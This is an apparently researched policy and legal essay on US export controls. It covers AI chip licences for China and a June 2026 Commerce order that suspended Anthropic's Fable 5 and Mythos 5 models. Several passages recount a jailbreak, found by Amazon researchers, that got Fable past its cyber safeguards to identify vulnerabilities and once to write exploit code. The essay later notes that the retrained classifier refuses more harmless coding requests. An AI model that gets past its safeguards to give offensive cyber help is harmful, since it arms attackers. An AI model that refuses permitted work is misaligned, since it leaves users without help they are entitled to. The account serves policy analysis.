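On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to release the confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about a quarter, but BIS did not necessarily refuse all the rest, because companies may have withdrawn some applications or still be waiting for an answer. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia H200s.

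The records also identify buyers. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers joined that list only after BIS had approved their licences. Before the release, outsiders had to guess at these figures. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the allowances for ByteDance and Tencent at up to 100,000 chips each.

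Few of the chips seem to have reached China, partly because Beijing has let in only small quantities. The entries run from December 2025 to May 2026 and are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Nvidia reported that H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, and it wrote off $400 million of excess stock. EconoTimes reported an estimate in November that 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, but that is more H200s than the released records show BIS had licensed Nvidia to sell.

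The 25 percent arrangement is still in place but cannot have raised much money so far. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from China. Meeks expects more hearings in January 2027.

### Six points of disclosure

Disclosure improved as the government moved from private notices to a published rule and tariff, but most of what the public knows about individual licences comes from Congress.

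| | Notices to Nvidia, 2022 and 2025 | 15 percent share, 2025 | H200 terms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public, through Nvidia's filings | Public | Public |
| Text | Not public | Not public | Rule and tariff public; draft licence conditions shared with buyers |
| Legal authority | Not named in the filings | None published | ECRA for the licences, section 232 for the tariff |
| Criteria | Products and destinations only | Not public | General conditions public; reasons for individual decisions not |
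| Factual grounds | A general risk of military or supercomputer use | Not public | General terms only |
| Exempted parties | Only the relief Nvidia disclosed | Not officially published | Buyers named in the House records, up to May 2026 |

### Informing exporters in Europe and Britain

The European Union and the United Kingdom have similar catch-all powers. Under Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item if its national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts for military goods exported without permission. Article 5 adds surveillance technology that may be used for repression or serious human rights violations.

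An EU exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. In the United States, an exporter who knows of a prohibited use automatically needs a licence. BIS also has jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods, which is why it could write to TSMC in Taiwan, while a Dutch or German authority can generally control only what leaves the EU.

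EU governments partly solve the problem of competitors who never received a letter by sharing information. A member state that imposes a catch-all requirement gives the other member states details of the items and end users where appropriate, and they must take those details into account. The public generally does not learn of the restriction. However, if all member states agree that essentially identical transactions in surveillance technology need authorisation, the European Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations in the EU's Official Journal.

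Great Britain kept a version of the EU's older regulation after Brexit, while Northern Ireland follows the current one. The British control on military end uses has covered China since 2022, and it applies only once the government informs the exporter. British companies therefore do not have to work out whether a Chinese customer has military ties, but they cannot tell from the published law which sales the government will stop.

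The Commission reports every year on authorisations and refusals across the EU, and the British government publishes quarterly statistics on licences granted, refused and revoked for each destination, with their value and a summary of the goods. Neither routinely publishes the notices or names the exporters who receive them. If the British government told a British chip designer to stop selling to China, the public would probably learn of it when the company explained a loss to its shareholders, as happened in the United States with the H20.

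## The June 2026 order that shut down two Anthropic models

The letters to Nvidia stopped future sales of a product. The "is informed" letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 applied to two models that customers were already using, one of them on general release. Commerce withdrew it 18 days later.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the version for general use, comes with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend software against attack.

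Glasswing had already caused friction with the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 12 American companies access to Mythos in April and then added about 40 more. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off the telecoms company without any such threat.

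The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. Officials were therefore considering these controls before they heard of any fault in the model.

### From a warning to a letter

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

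It isn't clear whether Jassy volunteered the information. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up on a call arranged for another purpose. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback.

On Friday officials held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and urged him to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was too specific to pose the danger they feared. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

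At some point that day, the government gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, treats this as the time allowed to comply with the letter. Herrera and Nolan say the deadline came before the letter, as part of a demand to fix the fault or remove the models. Their version fits the known times better, because the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, while Herrera and Nolan report only that both models were offline by 10 p.m.

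Commerce issued the letter without an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed this to a House committee in July and said no review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He also denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model.

### What the letter required

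Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter himself, although BIS's rules allow a much more junior official to issue such a notice. He required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to any destination, or releasing it to a foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had to apply for individually validated licences through BIS's ordinary online system and mention the letter in a field for additional information. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. Chip exporters can work with this kind of procedure because they have a limited number of buyers, but Anthropic described its model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

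Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) authorises Commerce to establish interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets BIS send an "is informed" notice where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

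An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first authority before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second works much like the supercomputer clause that BIS seems to have used against Nvidia's H20. Lawyers dispute whether either authority covers customers who use a model remotely.

Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply. The first press reports had mentioned only financial and civil ones.

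News organisations that saw the letter disagreed about whether Lutnick gave a reason. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick asserted the risk that section 744.22(b) requires but did not explain what led him to find it or how a foreign intelligence service would get the models.

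His legal description of the models was also incomplete. ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that he did not identify one. Published accounts of the letter also do not mention a test that Anthropic could meet to have the requirement lifted.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic shut down the two models worldwide to comply with a narrower ban. Lutnick did not order the company to cut off Americans, although some reports say the government ordered the worldwide shutdown.

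Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. It later added that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would have stopped the developer in Toronto, but not after she moved to Virginia, where the ban still applied to her. Foreign employees could also have been using an American company's Fable account. Anthropic risked criminal penalties for getting this wrong and had no time to build a system of checks, so it had a strong reason to switch off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

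*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It made the order harder for Americans to ignore. But the company's practical explanation is enough to explain the shutdown, and nobody has described a way it could have sorted its users by nationality that evening.

The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual work permit for skilled foreigners, could no longer use a model she might have helped build, even in the company's offices. Green card holders could keep using the model if BIS applied its usual definition of a foreign person.

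### The second letter, 26 June

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, and that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction.

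In his second letter, addressed to Brown, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide that model to the entities listed in Annex A, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor reported that there were more than 100 entities, all American, including government agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month.

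The exemption for foreign employees probably mattered most. The first letter had not required a licence for an American employee of an American bank to use Mythos 5, but Anthropic couldn't safely serve the bank without knowing who was using the model. The exemption removed the need to check.

Lutnick did not mention any change for Fable 5. On paper, Anthropic's foreign engineers therefore still needed a licence to use it, even though they could now use the other model, which had fewer safeguards. Officials may have reasoned that giving a short list of known users the less-guarded model was safer than opening the better-guarded one to the public, but they did not publish an explanation.

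He called the two models "the Covered Models". The term is unrelated to the "covered frontier models" in Executive Order 14409. He also reserved the right to change the list of entities "at any time", Axios reported.

### The third letter, 30 June

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in another letter to Brown. Spencer Fane list three commitments by Anthropic that he identified in it:

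- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

On the same day, Anthropic published a longer list of measures. The company would give government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders can't tell which items it had to accept to get its models back, or what would count as a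 breach.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. As a side effect, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Legally, he had only removed a licence requirement, and no published rule required his approval for a release. The government also still had influence over access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to anyone, but it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those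 abroad.

### What officials say happened, and what Anthropic says

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", gave the fullest version of the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos's full cyber capabilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. His account is partly second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after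 talking to people inside and outside government.

Anthropic says the bypass was narrow. On 12 June it said the vulnerabilities it had seen were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. When it released Fable, it had warned that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

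In a more detailed account on 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It had not mentioned this on 12 June. Anthropic also tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

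If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep attackers from getting the abilities shown in Amazon's report. Anthropic named the models it used, and the government has published nothing to contradict the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and they cover only the vulnerabilities in the report, so they don't rule out that the same technique could have drawn something worse from Fable than from a weaker model. An administration official argued that other models on the market posed less risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of capability, according to Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's*.

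The dispute over whether Amodei "refused" may be partly about words. Both sides agree that he defended the safeguards and did not withdraw Fable when asked. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. The settlement 18 days later included a better classifier. Anthropic probably could not have trained and tested one in 90 minutes that Friday afternoon, so the demand to fix the model or remove it was in practice a demand to remove it.

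The two sides also disagree about what the government had approved beforehand. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable after joint testing. An administration official told Axios that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic had said publicly that jailbreaks were likely.

Officials gave several reasons for the order, which implied different conditions for ending it. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. An official told Axios on the first evening that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied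 that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak and the controls. The suspicion would fit the letter's reference to military intelligence, but no evidence for it is public.

Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of Commerce responsible for assessing models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own specialists came to think well of the safeguards that Fable had when Lutnick restricted it. CAISI's assessment would be better evidence than either side's public statements.

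### How the order became public

Anthropic, unlike Nvidia, was still privately held, but it had to tell its customers why two models were no longer available, and it did so the same night. Most of the other public information about the order came from leaks.

Bloomberg reported on the letter on Tuesday 16 June and published its copy. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* confirms the date. A few lawyers had seen the text slightly earlier. Bullock (2026) wrote in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* that he had read it but that the PDF "isn't public yet".

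| Date | What became public | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The order's existence, whom it barred, and the shutdown | Anthropic, in a statement |
| 12 June | Lutnick's name, the licence requirement and one official's reasons | A leak to Axios |
| 13 June | Amazon's warning, Friday's calls and the suspicion of Chinese access | Sacks on X; unnamed sources quoted by Cai and Haslett and Albergotti |
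| 15–16 June | The stated risk of diversion to military intelligence | Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter on 15 June |
| 16 June | The text of the first letter | Bloomberg |
| 26 June | The second letter and its exemptions | Semafor, followed by Axios and Bloomberg |
| 30 June | The withdrawal of the controls, and Anthropic's commitments in general terms | Lutnick on X, and Anthropic |

The second letter came exactly two weeks after the first, not one week after, as Mayer Brown states. The order came three days after Fable's release, though Herrera and Nolan incorrectly count four.

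### The six points on three dates

Commerce itself seems not to have published the terms of any of the three letters until Lutnick's post of 30 June. By then the public knew much more about the legal basis than it had on 12 June, but the government had told it little about the evidence.

| | 12 June | 16 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public, through Anthropic | Public | Public, and confirmed by Lutnick |
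| Text | Not public | Public, through Bloomberg | First letter public; parts of the later two quoted by Lutnick or the press |
| Legal authority | "National security authorities", with no statute named | ECRA section 4817(b)(1) and EAR section 744.22(b) | Unchanged |
| Criteria | Not public | Only the general standard of "unacceptable risk" | Three broad commitments; no defined test for reimposing controls |
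| Factual grounds | Anthropic's understanding and an unnamed official's account | A stated risk, without supporting evidence | Anthropic's account of Amazon's report; the government's evidence not public |
| Exempted parties | No exemptions reported | No exemptions reported | Categories and approximate number reported; Annex A needed for the full list, though no licence was now required |

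## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

In his June letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated a foreign customer's use of a model as an export of that model. The order can lawfully cover ordinary users only if three conditions hold. The model must be an item that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover. Giving someone access to it must be an export or a release. And the two provisions Lutnick cited must allow a ban on every foreign person in the world.

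Opinions on the order's legal basis range from "facially plausible", Rozenshtein's phrase on 15 June, to unlawful. Mayer Brown reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeds the government's statutory authority. The essay in Harvard Law Review takes a position in between and calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". These views are closer than they look, because Rozenshtein was writing before the letter was public and he too thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export.

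### Weights, running model or answers

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) send an "is informed" letter about "any item subject to the EAR", so Commerce did not need to find Fable on the control list. But the model still has to be software or technology.

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), in the U.S. Code, treats technology as necessary know-how about some other item, such as the drawings for a turbine blade. Anthropic's service offers three candidates for the controlled item:

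| Possible item | Is it technology or software? | Does an ordinary user receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Probably | No |
| The running model | Disputed | No, only its answers |
| An individual answer | Sometimes, depending on its content | Yes |

Model weights fit the category of "technology" best. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the weights of the largest closed models under 4E091, where the E stands for technology. Harvard Law Review treats the entry as no longer usable because BIS announced in 2025 that it was ending the Diffusion Rule, but BIS regulations still contained the entry, along with a rule extending it to weights that companies produced abroad with controlled American chips. According to published accounts of his letter, Lutnick did not cite the entry. It might have covered foreign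 employees who work directly with the weights, but not customers, who never receive them.

The running model is a harder case. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Defense Department's technology security agency (DTSA), shows that a note in the EAR does list "models" among the forms technology can take, along with diagrams and formulae. But Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, so BIS could not have had Fable in mind when it was written. The bigger problem is that technology has to be necessary for something else, and Lutnick did not say what the model is necessary for. The government could call the running model software instead, but the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States are narrower, as explained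 below.

A model's individual answer can count as "technology" under the EAR if it has the right content. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might be information necessary to develop or use cyberattack equipment and software that the EAR already cover. This is probably the government's best argument about ordinary users, because they plainly receive the answers.

It still doesn't support the order Lutnick wrote, which required a licence for the two models rather than for a category of answers. Most answers have nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks. A Toronto developer who asks Fable to tidy up a web page, for example, receives no controlled know-how. Rozenshtein says Commerce would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

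Published information is also exempt, so an answer describing a software flaw that someone has already published would not count as an export. Anthropic said the flaws in Amazon's report were already known. The exemption less clearly applies to the code that Fable wrote to exploit one of them.

Lawyers also disagree about how closely the information has to be tied to the controlled item. Mayer Brown contrasts the statute's word "necessary" with "required" in the EAR, but the EAR's definition of technology, in the DTSA copy, also uses "necessary", which weakens the contrast. "Required" matters mainly for entries on the control list, which often cover only the information peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled performance. A general lesson on memory errors might be necessary for writing an attack program without being "required" in this sense. Because section 744.22(b) also covers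 unlisted items, the government could rely on the looser word, "necessary".

### Whether access is an export or a release

Commerce had to fit the order to one of the two kinds of export in section 734.13 of the EAR. One is an "actual shipment or transmission" out of the United States. The other is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which can happen through inspection or a spoken or written exchange.

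When the developer uses Fable from Toronto, only the model's answers leave the United States. After she moves to Virginia, nothing leaves the country, so the government has to show that the model's technology was released to her. She still sees no weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat her exchange with the model as a release of its technology, and concludes that without a release Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals within the country.

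The government could answer that Congress left the definition open. ECRA, as printed in the U.S. Code, defines "export" as a term that *includes* shipments and releases, which suggests that it might include other things. But in the EAR, BIS wrote that export *means* the listed activities, and it explains in the same part that its rules set out how far it has exercised its statutory power. If the statute does allow BIS to treat remote access as an export, BIS had not used that power by June. It could have amended the definition, even through an interim final rule that took effect at once, but Lutnick instead sent a letter under the existing rules.

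The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last overhauled these definitions in its 2016 *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, partly to clarify how they apply to cloud computing. Harvard Law Review quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and interprets it to mean that potential access is not necessarily one either. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*, the State Department stopped treating theoretical access to arms data as an export at the same time. The phrase "not necessarily" leaves BIS some discretion, but access must still reveal something to count as a release.

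### Three opinions on cloud computing

BIS had also answered companies' questions about cloud computing three times. Its opinions count against the order, though none concerned an AI model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2009 opinion on rented computing concerned a provider that could not see what its customers' programs did. Anthropic supplies the program as well as the machine and can monitor its use, so the comparison is imperfect.

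The second opinion, from 2011, concerned foreign computer administrators working for an American cloud company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains that BIS let them maintain the company's systems without deemed export licences because the company was not exporting its customers' data. The opinion did not exempt foreign staff generally. According to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, a company might still need a licence to let them see controlled technology or software other than customers' content. Under this opinion, an Anthropic engineer who opens the weights is in a much weaker position than one who types a question into Fable.

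The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2014 opinion on programs that foreign customers use without downloading. The bureau found that no software was exported, so it saw no basis for requiring a licence, even when the customer was a foreign government and the program was restricted encryption software. If Fable is software, this reasoning applies to it almost exactly. The bureau also cautioned that technology might still be exported, which fits Rozenshtein's theory about individual answers.

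The 2014 distinction is arguably artificial. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out at the time that someone using Photoshop on a distant server uses it just as they would on their own computer. A government worried about what people can do with a program has little reason to care where it runs. But someone who downloads a program can keep it after the supplier cuts them off, while a remote user loses it, as Fable's customers did on 12 June.

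The opinions don't bind BIS on new facts. BIS warned in the 2009 opinion that different circumstances may produce different obligations, and under the EAR, companies may not rely on advisory opinions as determinations that an item is subject to the rules. Still, Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on all three opinions and that BIS has left them on its website. Lutnick does not seem to have explained in his letter why they no longer applied.

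The government might have a stronger argument in a passage on software keys that BIS added to the EAR in December 2024. Under it, a key that gives someone "the ability to use" a program needs the same authorisation as the program itself. An API key allows a customer to use Fable, so if sending Fable to Toronto requires a licence, perhaps sending the key does too. However, BIS refers to the "initial export" of the software and its associated key, which suggests that it meant software the customer already holds. A broader reading would reverse the 2014 opinion for every controlled program in the cloud, and nothing in the text indicates that BIS intended that.

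The separate rule on passwords is less useful to the government. It covers "access information", the Bureau of Industry and Security's term for information that lets someone read encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. A Fable password gives access to an account but doesn't decrypt the model's weights.

### Distillation and object code

Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to a release because users can copy its abilities through distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this to its models. Concern about distillation may also have been part of the government's reasoning. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that press reports linked the order to fears that a China-linked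 group could distil Mythos, but he cautions that the reports rest on a single source.

Harvard Law Review responds that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release, by analogy with object code. BIS excludes object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct human-readable source code from it.

This argument works well for foreign users inside the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. For them, the better argument is that distillation doesn't move the model either. Only answers cross the border, and whoever collects them has to train a new model, which may be worse than the original. One developer's questions about her web page contribute nothing to distillation. A rule aimed at distillation would target huge volumes of queries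 and the companies behind them, and would not need to cover individual users such as a Canadian nurse with a Fable subscription.

### The exception for published material

The EAR do not cover technology or software once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". One example in section 734.7 is a subscription open to anyone who wants to buy the published information. Harvard Law Review considers this exclusion a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the regulations, since the company had put Fable on general sale.

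The publication exception seems a poor fit. Anthropic's subscribers could buy answers, but they could not obtain the model or pass it on, and Mythos was not on general sale at all. Relying on the exception would also create a tension in Anthropic's position. Saying that it had published Fable comes close to saying that users received Fable, which the company would need to deny on the question of release.

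The exception does protect developers who post their weights online for anyone to download, so the EAR are most favourable to the form of distribution that a government can least easily undo. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers gets no such protection, although it can shut the model off within hours.

### Military intelligence and the rest of the world

Suppose that remote access is an export after all. Lutnick would still need authority to restrict it for everyone.

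Section 744.22(b) concerns the risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. The named organisations include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A "military-intelligence end use" is limited to work such as developing, operating or repairing items on certain military lists in support of these organisations. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which of these uses the models made possible.

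He nevertheless applied the requirement to foreign nationals of every country. The government's best defence rests on the word "diversion", since a Russian officer could open an account under a Canadian name and Anthropic could not reliably distinguish him from a real Canadian user. BIS can also require a licence for exports to a friendly country if it expects the goods to be sent on to another country. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities provide a basis for the finding of risk, but calls a requirement covering every foreign person on these grounds "without precedent".

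The clause also allows BIS to control "specific exports". If the possibility that a customer is an impostor is enough to trigger the control, BIS could require a licence for every foreign sale of almost any online product, and the list of countries would barely limit its power. The licensing procedure suggests a narrower purpose too. In the 2024 text of section 744.22, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial and asks applicants for everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user. That makes sense for a shipment that might reach the GRU. A company applying to serve a Toronto hospital would have had no such information to give, and BIS would still have presumed denial.

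Section 4817 of ECRA has no such list of countries, which may be why Lutnick cited it as well. It also provides for notices like this one. In the copy on LegalFix, the Secretary may impose interim controls by telling a person that an export needs a licence. But this power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that subsection requires an interagency process, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. The agencies must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development at home, and whether controls would work. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.

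In section 4817, Congress attached the word "interim" to the controls, not to the identification of the technology. The natural reading is that Commerce can write to a company before it publishes a regulation, but only after the agencies have identified the technology. Commerce could object that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for the identification, which is a fair point about urgency but does not change what the word applies to. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's position that the letter needed no interagency review may be right about section 744.22(b), which does not mention one, but it is much harder to defend under section 4817.

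In a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo on 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. They cited subsection (b)(2)(B), but the notice and comment requirement is in subsection (a)(2). The provision they cited raises a different problem for Lutnick. It requires the Secretary to take account of lists of restricted countries and of potential users when setting the level of control, and there is little sign of that in a control that treats Canada and China alike.

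One provision permits a quick letter about military intelligence in certain countries, and the other permits wider controls after a slower process. Lutnick needed to impose the wider controls quickly, and citing both provisions together does not permit that.

He kept the theory when he ended the restrictions. He wrote in the letter of 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

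### Other laws Commerce could have used

The closest fit within the EAR is probably section 744.6, which restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign users, whether or not they export anything. The 2009 opinion helps the government here, because BIS said in it that even a cloud service outside the EAR could fall under this section if the provider knew it would directly assist with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons. ECRA also gives BIS power over Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services, and BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) put that power into the regulations. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the section to other intelligence and military users.

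An order on this basis could have barred Anthropic from serving the GRU or its Chinese counterpart without treating a chat as an export. It would have been much narrower, because it could not easily have covered Canadians, but it would have more closely matched the danger Lutnick gave as his reason.

BIS could also have published a control in its 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items it has not yet permanently classified. Mayer Brown suggests this as a way to tell all developers which technical thresholds worry the government. A published control would have answered the complaint that Commerce singled out one company. But it would still have applied only to exports, so the dispute about remote access would have remained.

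The Treasury has broader powers over services, and using them avoids the question of what counts as an export. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president declare a national emergency and restrict dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control already uses IEEPA to bar certain cloud-based services to Russia.

But Congress limited IEEPA in a way that it did not limit the EAR. The Berman Amendment stops the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", a category meant to protect the free exchange of ideas. According to Harvard Law Review, the amendment arguably covers Fable and its answers, and Legion LegalTech makes the same argument in its complaint. The company's argument is harder to make because Lutnick acted under ECRA, not IEEPA, and because the Treasury's exemption covers material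 that already exists, whereas Fable writes each answer on request. The amendment would be a more serious obstacle if the government tried again under IEEPA.

Harvard Law Review also considers Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign adversaries exploiting American communications technology, but finds it a worse fit because its drafters had imports in mind. The State Department's powers over arms might also apply, since they cover "defense services" as well as goods, and section 4817 expressly leaves them intact. To use them here, the government would have had to designate a model that Anthropic sold to the general public, or the service of running it, as subject to the arms rules.

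### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill on this question since before Fable existed. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to items in addition to exports, reexports and transfers. The government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains.

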